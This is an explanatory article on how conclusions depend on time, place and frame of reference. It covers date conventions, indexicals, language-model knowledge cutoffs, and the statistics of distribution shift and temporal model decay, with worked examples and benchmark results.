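# Time, place and frame of reference in AI inference: distribution shift and temporal reasoning failures

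## How conclusions depend on time, place and frame of reference

Most conclusions that people and computer programs draw from text and data hold only for a particular time, place and point of view. For example, the message "The meeting is on 03/04 at 9" means 4 March in the United States, where people write the month first, but 3 April in most of Europe, where the day comes first. W3C's *Date formats*, a guide from the body that sets standards for the web, adds that Japan puts the year first, which gives the string 03/04/02 three readings: 4 March 2002, 3 April 2002 and 2 April 2003.

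The message also lacks a year. Someone who reads it the American way on 20 March finds that the date has passed. Either the meeting is over, the sender means next year, or the sender puts the day before the month. The message lacks a time zone too, and nine in the morning in New York is two in the afternoon in London. Colleagues in one office read such messages without trouble because they share a date convention, a calendar and a clock.

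An AI model's time, place and frame of reference often all differ from its user's. It may rely on outdated data, assume the current year is an earlier one, apply one country's law to a question about another, or confuse its own left with someone else's.

### Context variables and consistent error

A context variable is a feature of the situation, such as the date, the country or the viewpoint, that changes which conclusion is correct. The sender's country is a context variable for the date 03/04, which can mean 3 April or 4 March. It hardly matters for 25/12, which can only mean 25 December because there is no twenty-fifth month.

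Ignoring a context variable produces systematic errors. Suppose a program enters meetings in a calendar and always reads the month first. Typing slips would make some entries too early and others too late, and over many messages they would largely cancel. The date-format error does not cancel, because every time a European writes 03/04 for 3 April, the program enters 4 March, thirty days early. The error never affects Americans, who write the month first, but it can affect Europeans on 132 days of the year. Each month has twelve days whose number could also stand for a month, which makes 144 dates, and twelve of those, such as 05/05, read the same both ways.

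The errors can make a date too early or too late. A European's 03/04 is read as thirty days too early, and 04/03 as thirty days too late. The errors are consistent in the sense that context determines them, so anyone who knows the sender's country can predict the mistake.

More data of the same kind does not correct the errors a program makes by ignoring context. Call the message *x*, the context *c* and the correct answer *f(x, c)*. A program that ignores *c* can only compute some *g(x)*, which gives each message the same answer in every context. Suppose that 80 of every 100 people who write 03/04 are American and mean 4 March, while the other 20 are European and mean 3 April. The best single answer is 4 March, which is wrong for the 20 Europeans. A million more messages in the same proportions would make the program's estimate of those proportions more exact, but its answer would still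 be wrong for 20 of every 100 senders. If the program then moves to an office where only 20 of every 100 senders are American, its accuracy on this string drops from 80% to 20%, although the program has not changed. When the answer is a number rather than a choice, the *g(x)* with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the correct answers, weighted by how often each context occurs with that message. This mean may not be correct in any context.

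One solution is to write the context into the text. W3C's *Use international date format (ISO)* recommends writing 3 April 2002 as 2002-04-03, a format that can also include the time and time zone. Much of ordinary language is hard to make explicit in this way.

### Words whose reference depends on the situation

The string 03/04 is ambiguous because it has a small, fixed set of readings. "Tomorrow" has one meaning, the day after the day of speaking, but the day it refers to changes daily. In *Demonstratives*, the philosopher David Kaplan (1977) calls such words indexicals. Their meaning gives a rule for finding what they refer to in a context of use. Kaplan's list includes "I", "you", "here", "now", "yesterday" and "present". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals*, a context in this theory contains at least a speaker, a time, a place and a possible world (one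 complete way things could be). The fixed rule is the word's "character", and what the rule yields in a given context is its "content".

"Left", "right" and "behind" also seem to be indexicals. A cup to the left of the plate for one diner is to the right of it for the diner opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists these words among the disputed candidates, since some theorists want to keep the class of indexicals small. Whether or not they are indexicals, nobody can check that the cup is to the left of the plate without a frame of reference, meaning the origin and directions a speaker uses to describe a position.

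The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel guessed in 1954 that "more than 90 per cent" of the declarative sentences people produce in their lives depend on context in this way. The philosopher François Recanati quotes the remark in *Relativized propositions* (2002). A bibliography entry from the publisher John Benjamins explains the distinction behind this guess with two examples. People can use "It is raining" to make different statements on different occasions, while "Ice floats on water" always expresses the same one.

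Whether "It is raining" is true depends on the place, but the sentence contains no word for one, so a search for words that signal dependence on context would miss this. Recanati takes a clearer example from the philosopher John Perry, in which a four-year-old girl says "it's five o'clock". Whether that is true depends on the time zone, but the time zone is not part of what she says, and she may never have heard of time zones. The "at 9" in the message about the meeting also leaves out the time zone.

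A delay between writing and reading makes words like "now" harder to interpret. Kaplan mentions the recorded greeting "I am not here now" on an answering machine, where "now" has to mean the time of playback, not the time of recording. In the same note, Kaplan reports Keith Donnellan's suggestion that if sound travelled very slowly, a language might have two words for "now", one for the moment of speaking and one for the moment of hearing. Written archives have a similar delay but no second word. A web page from 2019 that mentions "the current prime minister" still contains those words years later.

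According to Recanati, philosophers now commonly reject the idea that a writer can remove all dependence on who is speaking and when by replacing sentences like "I am hungry" with ones like "John is hungry at noon on 3 April". He says the idea was just as commonly accepted in the first half of the twentieth century, when Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap were among those who held it. Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979) helped to change philosophers' minds with the case of a professor who wants to be on time for a department meeting and correctly believes that it begins at noon. At noon the professor sits motionless in the office, then suddenly gets up. The professor already believed that the meeting starts at noon, so that belief can't explain the change. The professor gets up because of a new belief, that the meeting starts *now*. Perry calls beliefs about who one is, where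 one is and what time it is "locating beliefs". The paper also describes two lost campers who trust every sentence of the same guidebook but disagree about where they are.

Nelson Goodman had thought it a weak objection that one needs outside knowledge to see that a dated sentence translates a sentence with "now" in it. One also needs outside knowledge to see that "L'Angleterre" translates "England", he argued, and nobody calls that a bad translation. His reply has some force as a point about which statements are true, but it does not help the professor, who still needs to know what time it is now. Similarly, a reader with a complete archive of correctly dated facts still needs a reference date, the date that counts as "now" for the question. That is usually today, but someone who asks who held an office "as of June 2019" has set a different one.

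### Training and inference

A predictive model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. To build one, developers collect examples that pair an input with the correct answer, such as a patient's record and whether the patient returned to hospital within a month. In training, a program runs the model on these examples, measures how far its outputs are from the correct answers, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. Developers then usually fix the parameters and run the model on new inputs whose answers nobody knows yet, which is called inference.

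Context can be lost at either stage. If the hospital's records do not include the year or the name of the ward, the model cannot learn to link those features to the answer, even if they strongly affect it. Because the parameters are fixed after training, the model also keeps applying the patterns of its training period after the hospital has changed its admission rules or begun to serve different patients. Such a difference between the training data and the data in use is called a distribution shift. There are several kinds, with different remedies.

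### What a language model has to go on

Developers train a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, in two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word or piece of a word in text from a huge collection, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next word or piece more likely. In post-training, developers use examples of good answers and scores for the model's own answers to turn this text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic (2026) describes both stages for its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 and lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models among the training data. Text of this sort comes from many years and countries, and much of it is undated.

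At inference, a model continues a text supplied by the user and the surrounding software. The user writes the prompt, and the company running the service usually places a system prompt before it, a set of standing instructions and facts that applies to the whole conversation. The system prompt is one of the main ways a model gets the current date. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives the text for Claude Haiku 4.5, which includes a slot for the current date. Anthropic notes that these prompts apply to its own apps but not to the API, the service through which other developers build Claude into their products. Those developers therefore have to supply the date themselves. Outsiders can't always reconstruct what a given chat contained, because Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats without web search, and keeps the other versions private.

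A system prompt can also correct a single outdated fact. The programmer Simon Willison compared two published versions of Claude's system prompt and found that the one for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. According to Willison, the model would otherwise deny that Trump was president, because its training data became sparse too early and contained a lot about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. The version for Claude 4.7, which has more recent training data, omits the line.

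Tools can also give a model current information. The model writes a request, such as a search query or a short program. The surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model continues. Web search can bring in yesterday's news, and a program can read a computer's clock. An agent is a model that works through a task in many such steps. Tools are not always available, since an organisation's administrator can switch web search off, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*.

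Without tools or useful information in its system prompt, a language model can draw only on what it learned in training. That knowledge stops at the knowledge cutoff, the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns that a model may not be aware of anything that happened later. The training data also contain less about the months just before the cutoff, because people keep writing about events for years after they happen. Anthropic therefore gives two dates, a "training data cutoff" and an earlier "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's *Choosing a model* listed these as July 2025 and January 2025.

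Anthropic's own pages do not consistently distinguish the end of a model's training data from the date up to which its knowledge is reliable. The help page says the training data for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ends in August 2025, whereas an Anthropic overview from the spring of 2026 gives January 2026 for the training data and August 2025 for reliable knowledge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the help page uses the later of the model's two dates. *LLMLagBench* (2025) shows that the date a developer states, the date the model gives and the date outside testers measure can all differ.

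### Missing, unused and misapplied context

An assistant that schedules a meeting on the wrong day may have made one of three kinds of error, and each needs a different fix.

The context may be missing. If the assistant receives only the seven words of the message, it cannot infer the sender's country. A guess will often be right, but the only sound responses are to ask, give both readings, or look the answer up. The system's developer can fix this by giving the assistant the missing information.

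A model may also fail to use context it has. Suppose the email's signature includes a Manchester address, but the assistant still writes 4 March because month-first dates dominated its training data. Perry's professor would be in the same position if he could see a clock on the office wall but had not connected the time with the meeting. Adding more context would not help much. The fix has to change how the model handles the information it already has, through further training or through instructions that make it work out the date convention before it answers.

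Misapplied context is the reverse error, in which a model lets a feature of the situation change an answer that does not depend on it. W3C warns web designers about a version of this error. A site can format dates to match the language preferences that a browser reports, but the format should generally match the language of the page. Someone in Berlin who reads an American page expects American dates. Similarly, an assistant that has the user's location might apply German law to a contract that the parties agreed would be governed by Texas law.

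A tester can tell the three apart by holding the question fixed and varying the context. If the assistant gets the date wrong from the bare message but right once the sender's country is added, the context was missing. If the text gives the country and switching it from Britain to the United States leaves the answer at 4 March, the assistant did not use the context. If the answer changes when the tester switches a feature that should make no difference, the assistant has misapplied that feature. A test that only includes questions where the date or country matters cannot detect misapplied context, and a model that adjusts every answer to the user's location would get full marks on it. Training against unused context may well push a model toward making such adjustments, so the tester also needs questions like Bar-Hillel's ice on water, where the right answer stays the same.

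## Why a change in the data makes a trained model wrong

Call a model's input X, such as a patient's record, and the correct answer Y, such as whether the patient returned to hospital within a month. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each pair. In a distribution shift, P(X, Y) differs between training and use, and the effect on the model depends on which part of it has changed. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

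P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

In the first split, P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X), which a predictive model estimates, is the probability of each answer given the input. In the second, P(Y) is how often each answer occurs, and P(X|Y) is the probability of each input given the answer.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a public smoking ban may change how much people smoke without changing the risk of lung cancer for someone with given smoking habits. Amos Storkey uses this example in a chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009).

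In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, pneumonia may be much more common in January than in August but look the same on an X-ray in both months (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018, *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*).

In concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes, even if each input is as common as before. For example, if a hospital starts keeping its patients longer, a record that used to predict readmission may no longer do so.

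In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) formally define the three kinds of shift and call concept shift the hardest. They considered it impossible to solve cases in which both factors of a split change at once. They also found that earlier authors had used "covariate shift" in contradictory ways, in one case for a change in P(Y|X).

The definitions depend on whether the input causes the answer or the answer causes the input. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so the answer causes the input and P(X|Y) is more likely to stay stable. In the credit card fraud example, the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, so the input causes the answer and P(Y|X) is more likely to stay stable.

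Label shift usually changes P(Y|X) as well. During an epidemic, a cough is a stronger sign of pneumonia than usual, although pneumonia causes coughing no more often than before. A model of P(Y|X) therefore becomes inaccurate under label shift, but in this case a simple formula can correct it.

Storkey describes several other kinds of shift, including domain shift, which is a change in how people measure or describe the same thing. For example, inflation changes what a price means, and a change in the frame of reference changes what a position means. The string 03/04 is another example, because two people can mean the same day but follow different rules for writing it.

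### Averages over missing context

A model that does not receive a context variable C, such as the season, learns an average over contexts:

P(Y|X) = Σ_c P(c|X) P(Y|X, c)

The sum runs over the possible contexts c. Each term is the probability of the answer in that context, weighted by how often the input came from that context in the training data.

Suppose that among patients with a fever, the probability of flu is 0.6 in winter and 0.1 in summer, and that 80% of the training cases are from winter. A model given only the fever as input learns a flu probability of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is 0.4 too high in summer and 0.1 too low in winter. Chance typically moves this estimate by about 0.05 with 100 training cases and 0.005 with 10,000. A larger dataset with the same share of winter cases therefore brings the estimate closer to 0.5 but doesn't correct the error in either season.

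The usual way of testing a model would miss this error. Developers hold back some of their data, train on the rest and compare the model's predictions with the held-back answers. If the held-back cases have the same mix of seasons, the model predicts flu in half of them, and half of them turn out to have it. The estimate is 0.1 too low for 80% of the cases and 0.4 too high for the other 20%, so the errors cancel out. Scoring summer and winter separately would reveal the problem.

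If the records include the season, the input is fever and season together, and the probability of flu given both is the same in training and in use. Going from the training mix to a summer clinic is then a covariate shift, and a model that has learned both rates needs no correction. Without the season, the probability of flu given the input falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so the change is no longer a covariate shift. It may be a label shift, if flu is rarer in summer, or a concept shift, if the illness also produces fever less often. The kind of shift therefore depends on which variables are recorded as well as on what changed in the world. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) examines whether a covariate shift is still one after some of the covariates (the input variables) have been dropped.

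The missing context may be something no one thought to record. Storkey describes data that come from several hidden sources whose proportions change, and suggests that this may be the most common kind of shift. For instance, traffic on a university's network varies over the year with the student groups that are present. The same formula applies, with the hidden source in place of the season.

### Label shift and base rates

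A medical test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity comes out positive for 90% of people with the disease and negative for 90% of people without it. In a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, 200 of every 1,000 patients are ill and 800 are healthy. The test comes out positive for 180 of the ill patients and 80 of the healthy ones. The positive predictive value, the share of people testing positive who have the disease, is therefore 180 out of 260, or 69%.

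In a town where only 2% of people have the disease, 18 of the 20 ill people in a group of 1,000 test positive, as do 98 of the 980 healthy people. The positive predictive value is now 18 out of 116, or about 16%. The test's error rates are the same as before, but a model trained in the clinic would still estimate a 69% chance of illness for each patient who tests positive.

Odds, meaning the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite, make the correction easy. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease after a positive result are the odds beforehand times 0.9/0.1 = 9, a factor that depends only on the test. The odds beforehand were 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 in the clinic and are 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204 in the town. To correct the model, multiply its odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old:

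2.25 × (0.0204 / 0.25) = 0.184

Odds of 0.184 are a probability of about 16%, the same as the count gave. The model doesn't need retraining, but its original probabilities must be right for the clinic, and we must know how common the disease is in the town.

Lipton and colleagues show how to estimate that frequency without any new diagnoses. If a share *d* of the town is ill, the share of positive results is 0.9*d* + 0.1(1 − *d*). In the town, 11.6% of tests are positive, so *d* = 0.02. When there are more than two possible answers, the method solves a system of such equations using the model's confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each output for each correct answer. The method requires that every answer occur in the training data and that the equations have a unique solution. The fever-only flu model fails the second condition because it outputs 0.5 for everyone, however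 much flu there is.

The estimate can also be imprecise when the disease is rare. With 1,000 people tested, the share of positives varies by chance by about one percentage point, so the estimate of *d* varies by about 1.3 points, which is large compared with the true value of 2%. With 100,000 people, the variation in the estimate falls to about 0.13 points.

All this assumes a label shift. Under a covariate shift, the share of ill people among those with a given result stays as it was in the clinic, at 69% of positives and 2.7% of negatives. If 11.6% of a town tests positive, about 10% of its people are then ill (0.116 × 0.69 + 0.884 × 0.027), five times the label-shift estimate of 2%. The label-shift estimate is the believable one here because the disease causes the test result, but that judgement comes from medical knowledge. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023)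 notes that, in the setting it studies, the data alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of shift. According to *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022), estimates under the two assumptions tend to differ conspicuously.

Real shifts often don't fit either assumption exactly. A disease might become rarer among children but stay just as common among adults, so no single ratio corrects the odds for everyone. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) handles this by letting the frequency of each answer change separately for each value of some features, such as age. The method still requires the remaining features to have the same distribution as before for a given answer and age.

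### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, developers can try to make the old cases resemble the new ones by counting some of them more than others. Let *p(x)* be the frequency of input *x* in training, *q(x)* its frequency in use, and *L(x, y)* the model's loss, a number for how bad its output is when the correct answer is *y*. The average loss in use is

Σ q(x) P(y|x) L(x, y) = Σ p(x) P(y|x) [q(x)/p(x)] L(x, y)

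with both sums over all pairs of *x* and *y*. The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution, with each case weighted by *q(x)/p(x)*. Training on the weighted cases therefore aims at low loss in use, although nobody has seen a single correct answer from there. This is importance weighting, which Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, trace to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira.

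The derivation holds under two conditions. First, P(Y|X) must be the same in training and in use, because the same P(y|x) appears on both sides. Second, every input that occurs in use must also occur in training, because otherwise *p(x)* is zero and the weight is undefined. In practice, developers also have to estimate the weights from unlabelled inputs. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing theory assumes that the weights have an upper limit or are known exactly, and both assumptions often fail.

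Even correct weights give chance more influence on the result, because they reduce the effective sample size. Suppose 80% of patients in the training hospital are under 65, while in the new hospital 80% are 65 or over. Younger patients get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and older ones 0.8/0.2 = 4. Out of 1,000 training patients, the 200 older ones now carry 80% of the total weight. By a standard formula (the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights), the 1,000 patients are equivalent to about 308 equally weighted ones.

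A common compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half turns weights of 0.25 and 4 into 0.5 and 2, which corrects less but gives steadier results. The best power depends on things nobody knows in advance, such as how noisy the answers are, so Zhang and colleagues fit models with several powers and combine them.

Weighting is unnecessary if the model is flexible enough to represent the true relation between X and Y and has enough data, because it then learns the right answer for every input, whatever the mix of inputs. Weighting helps when the model is too simple, as in Storkey's example of a straight line fitted to curved data. The line can't follow the whole curve, so it is better to fit it closely in the region where people will use it. Storkey regards the benefit as computational, since a more flexible model could have fitted the whole curve.

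Importance weighting cannot correct concept shift, because it changes how much each old case counts but not the answer recorded for it. If the correct answer for some input has changed from yes to no, all the training examples of that input are still labeled yes, and counting them four times makes no difference. In the fever-only flu model, every patient has the same input, so every weight is 1 and the estimate stays at 0.5. If the records include the season, weighting for a summer clinic gives winter cases a weight of 0 and summer cases a weight of 5, and the estimate becomes 0.1, the correct value for summer.

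### Why time is a hard case

Recording the season works because seasons recur, but a model trained on data up to 2025 has no cases from 2026. If the date is one of the inputs, *p(x)* is therefore zero for every case the model will meet, and no weighting can help. Leaving the date out avoids the division by zero, but it assumes that the relation between the other inputs and the answer is the same in 2026 as before.

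In another chapter of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, the philosopher David Corfield connects this problem to Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" from 1955. Goodman defined an object as "grue" if it is observed before a certain time *t* and is green, or is not observed before *t* and is blue. Every emerald observed before *t* is both green and grue, so the same observations support the prediction that an emerald first observed after *t* will be green and the prediction that it will be blue. Similarly, a hospital's records up to 2025 fit the rule "flu has probability 0.6 among winter fever patients" and the rule "0.6 until the end of 2025 and 0.2 from then on" equally well.

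Goodman argued that "grue" can't be rejected just because its definition mentions a time, since someone who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention a time to define "green". He thought people trust "green" because it has a long record of successful predictions. Corfield puts more weight on background knowledge. Nothing in mineralogy or optics connects an emerald's colour with the date someone first sees it. Background knowledge does connect a leaf's colour with the time of year, so nobody who has seen only green leaves from May to July expects them to be green in November.

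Anyone forecasting next winter's flu has to assume that the rate will stay the same, that a trend will continue, or that the rate will follow some cause the hospital can measure, such as how many people are vaccinated, or make some other assumption linking the past to the future. More past data can make some of these assumptions more plausible, but a rule that matches one of them up to the last record and changes only afterward will always fit that data equally well.

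The alternative is to collect some correct answers from the new period as soon as they are available. Storkey writes that in most cases a practitioner would be negligent not to check a model in the environment where it will be used, and that even a few correct answers from that environment are very informative. For example, the flu model predicts that ten of 20 summer patients with a fever have flu, but only about two do. This check comes too late for a single forecast, such as an election result.

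### Carrying a causal finding to another population

A trial measures what happens when researchers give people a treatment, which can differ from what happens when people choose it themselves. Judea Pearl writes what a trial measures as P(y|do(x)), the probability of outcome *y* if someone sets the treatment to *x*. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) ask when such a finding is "transportable", meaning that researchers can work out the effect in a new population from the old trial and observations of the new population, without another trial.

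Their first example is a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. If *z* is age, the formula is

P_NY(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P_LA(y|do(x), z) P_NY(z)

A treatment's average effect in New York can be estimated from its effect at each age in Los Angeles and the share of each age group in New York. Suppose the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in younger people and by 30 in older people. If 30% of people in Los Angeles are older, the average effect there is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 points. If 60% of people in New York are older, the average effect there is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22 points.

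The formula uses the same arithmetic as importance weighting and makes the same main assumption, that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. Pearl and Bareinboim write such assumptions into a diagram in which arrows show what causes what and extra nodes mark where the two populations may differ. The formula is valid if none of these differences is still connected to the outcome once the treatment and *z* are fixed. The treatment must not affect *z*.

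The formula can fail if *z* is only a proxy for the variable that matters. The researchers' second example uses language skill in place of age, which was not recorded. Skill has no effect on the outcome but is correlated with age. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the older people in Los Angeles are exactly those with high skill. The trial then finds an effect of 10 points at low skill and 30 at high skill. In New York, 60% of people have high skill. If that is because New Yorkers are older, the formula's answer of 22 points is right. If New York has the same ages as Los Angeles but people there learn the language earlier, the true effect is still 16 points, and the reweighting has introduced an error. The recorded data look the same in both situations, so choosing the right number requires knowing why the cities differ.

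The two populations can also be the same place at different times. Pearl and Bareinboim describe a trial that finds cholesterol to be a good predictor of heart disease. Drug makers then rush to sell cholesterol-lowering products, which changes how cholesterol levels are distributed and how they respond to treatment. Here *z*, the cholesterol level, lies between the treatment and the outcome, so the age formula is wrong. Under Pearl and Bareinboim's causal assumptions, researchers should weight the trial's results by how common each cholesterol level now is among people who take the treatment, P(z|x), rather than how common it is overall.

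For some diagrams, no formula exists. If every causal mechanism might differ between the two cities, the Los Angeles trial is of no use in New York, and researchers have only what they can observe there. They may then be unable to separate the effect of the treatment from that of hidden factors that influence both who takes it and who recovers. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure for deciding whether a formula exists for any given diagram of this kind. Researchers must first draw the diagram, which requires knowledge of both populations.

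### A bound on error in a new domain

Someone who cannot say which factor has changed may still want to know how bad the result could be. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a limit for classifiers that answer yes or no. A domain in their theory is a distribution of inputs together with a rule for the correct answers, and their example is a spam filter that its developers trained on one group's email and now want to adapt for a new user. Apart from a term for chance variation, which shrinks as the samples grow, the limit is

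error in the new domain ≤ error in the old domain + ½*d* + λ

The first term is the classifier's ordinary error rate on data like its training data. The second measures how much the new inputs differ from the old ones. Two classifiers can agree on nearly all old inputs but disagree on many new ones, and the old data then give little reason to prefer one to the other. The divergence *d*, which ranges from 0 to 2, is twice the largest gap between a pair's disagreement rates on old and new inputs, over all pairs of classifiers that the developers might use. Developers can estimate *d* without knowing any correct answers, by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the two are hard to tell apart, *d* is small.

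The last term, λ, is the combined error of the best joint classifier, the one whose errors in the two domains have the smallest sum. If λ is large, no single classifier does well in both domains, so we can't expect training on the old domain to produce a good classifier for the new one.

The proof of the limit combines three inequalities. First, a classifier's error in the new domain is at most the best joint classifier's error there plus the rate at which the two classifiers disagree there. Second, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement in the old domain plus ½*d*. Third, their rate of disagreement in the old domain is at most the sum of their errors there.

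The flu example shows why both *d* and λ are necessary. Suppose winter is the old domain, summer is the new one, and fever is the only input. A classifier that always answers "flu" is wrong for 40% of patients in winter and 90% in summer. Since every input is the same, *d* is zero, and comparing the inputs would not reveal the change. The best joint classifier always answers "no flu", with errors of 60% and 10%, so λ is 0.7. The limit is 0.4 + 0 + 0.7 = 1.1, which is true but useless because no error rate exceeds 1. Adding the season as an input allows a classifier to answer "flu" in winter and "no flu" in summer, which lowers λ to 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. But the season also separates old inputs from new ones perfectly, so ½*d* rises to 1. The limit is again useless, because winter data alone can't determine what the classifier should answer in summer.

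*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) likewise concludes that a meaningful limit needs one term for the difference in inputs and another for the difference in correct answers. Developers need some correct answers from the new domain to estimate the second term. Once they have a few, they can train on data from both domains and choose how much weight to give each. Ben-David and colleagues show that as the new domain's weight approaches 1, the penalty from *d* and λ shrinks to zero, but the error from having few new cases grows. The best weight depends on how many cases come from each domain and how far apart the domains are.

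## How much accuracy is lost over time and between sites

A model that estimated flu cases from web searches did very well in 2008, but in 2013 it predicted about twice the true number. This failure shows that the loss of accuracy can be large, but not how large it usually is. To measure this, researchers train a model on data up to some date, hold back a few cases from the same years, and compare the model's score on those cases with its score on later ones.

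### Training on the past, testing on the future

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison on six tasks from five datasets. One model, trained only on photos from before 1970, predicts a student's gender from an American high school yearbook photo. Another sorts satellite images from 2016 and 2017 into 62 types of land use after training on images from 2002 to 2015. Two models use the diagnosis and treatment codes in hospital records, one to predict whether a patient will return within 15 days and the other to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. The last two models classify text, one assigning news articles to categories from their headlines and the other assigning scientific preprints to fields from their titles.

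| Task | Years covered | Score on training years | Score on later years | Drop in points | Best later score of 13 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook photos | 1930–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 | 84.3 |
| Land use | 2002–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 | 54.1 |
| Return to hospital | 2008–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 | 66.4 |
| Death in hospital | 2008–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 | 78.0 |
| News headlines | 2012–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 | 71.2 |
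| Preprint titles | 2007–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 | 50.4 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for predicting death in hospital. Few patients die, so a model that always predicts survival would be right most of the time. For this task the table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

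The six drops average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting score. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 20%. These averages don't represent a typical task, because Yao and colleagues only accepted datasets on which performance dropped substantially and gradually.

The loss did not always grow with time. The land-use and hospital models got worse as the test years moved further from the training years, but the yearbook models did better on photos from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986.

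The last column of the table shows that special training methods helped little. Ordinary training minimises the average error on all the old data at once. Invariant learning looks for patterns that hold in every period, on the theory that they will also hold in the next one. One such method, GroupDRO, minimises the error in the worst period instead of the average. Continual learning trains the model on one period after another and tries to preserve what it learned earlier, for example by penalising changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier periods.

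Each approach helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and Yao and colleagues conclude that no method was consistently more robust than ordinary training. All four continual-learning methods beat ordinary training by more than four points on preprint titles, but did about ten points worse on land use and on death in hospital. Invariant learning did best on death in hospital, where its top method gained five points. But repeated runs of ordinary training on that task varied by nine points, so the gain may be due to chance. On preprint titles, one invariant method did ten points worse than ordinary training.

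Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tried to use a model's past parameters to predict parameters that would work well on future data. A developer who has saved a copy of the parameters after each year of training can average the copies, or can extrapolate by adding some multiple of the last year's change to the latest copy. The researchers tested both methods on Wild-Time data and news articles, with models of up to 770 million parameters. Neither method consistently beat using the latest copy, and the best multiple for extrapolation was sometimes negative, which means a step back towards the older model. Shrinking all the latest parameters slightly was the only technique that never made results noticeably worse.

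Madaan and colleagues trained one news summarisation model only once, in January 2012, and updated another every month. On news from later months, the first model had about 30% higher perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word.

### Harder data or an outdated model

A lower score in later years can mean that the model is out of date, or that the later cases are harder for any model. For instance, if male and female students' hairstyles were less distinct in 1980 than in 1960, a model would make more mistakes when classifying the 1980 photos by gender, even if it was trained on photos from that year.

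Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, separate the two by comparing the old model with a reference model trained on the later period. Let *A(t, τ)* be the accuracy at time *τ* of a model trained at time *t*. Their basic measure is

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

with a maximum of 1. If later cases are harder for everyone, both accuracies fall and the ratio stays near 1. If the old model is out of date, only the top number falls.

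One of the yearbook models was 99% accurate on photos from its training period, which ended around 1970, and 77% accurate on photos from the following years. Its average accuracy on those later photos was about 90% of the reference model's, so the reference model must have scored about 86%. Of the 22 points lost, roughly 13 came from harder photos and nine from the model's age, and retraining could recover only the nine.

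The ratio is reliable only if the reference model is good. If the later period has too little data to train one well, the old model looks more up to date than it is.

Iovine and colleagues also measure how long a model stays usable. Their "stability horizon" is the longest gap between training and use at which the ratio is still above a chosen level. It averaged 5.1 years for a land-use model that they updated with each year's images, but the level was 0.6, so a model could lose 40% of the achievable accuracy and still count as stable. A hospital would probably choose a higher level and get a shorter horizon.

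Their "drift horizon" is the time accuracy takes to move from its starting value by more than a set total. It averaged about six years for nearly every method, which they interpret as a common limit on adaptation. But the test covered only six years, and they recorded a 7 whenever a model had not crossed the threshold by then. For the updated land-use model, eight of the ten values were 7s. The agreement between methods therefore mostly reflects the length of the test.

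### The shapes of decline

Wild-Time splits each dataset at one date, so it can't show how a model's performance changes from week to week. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, simulated 20,000 deployments for each combination of dataset and model type. In each simulation, they trained the model on the year of data before a random date and tested it after a random delay. They then divided the mean squared error after the delay by the error at the time of training.

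The study tested four common types of model on 32 datasets, for 128 combinations. The models were a linear regression, two methods that combine many decision trees, and a neural network. They predicted flight delays at 15 airports, the closing prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. All of them predicted well at first, explaining 70% to 90% of the variation in the outcome, and none of the datasets contained an abrupt change.

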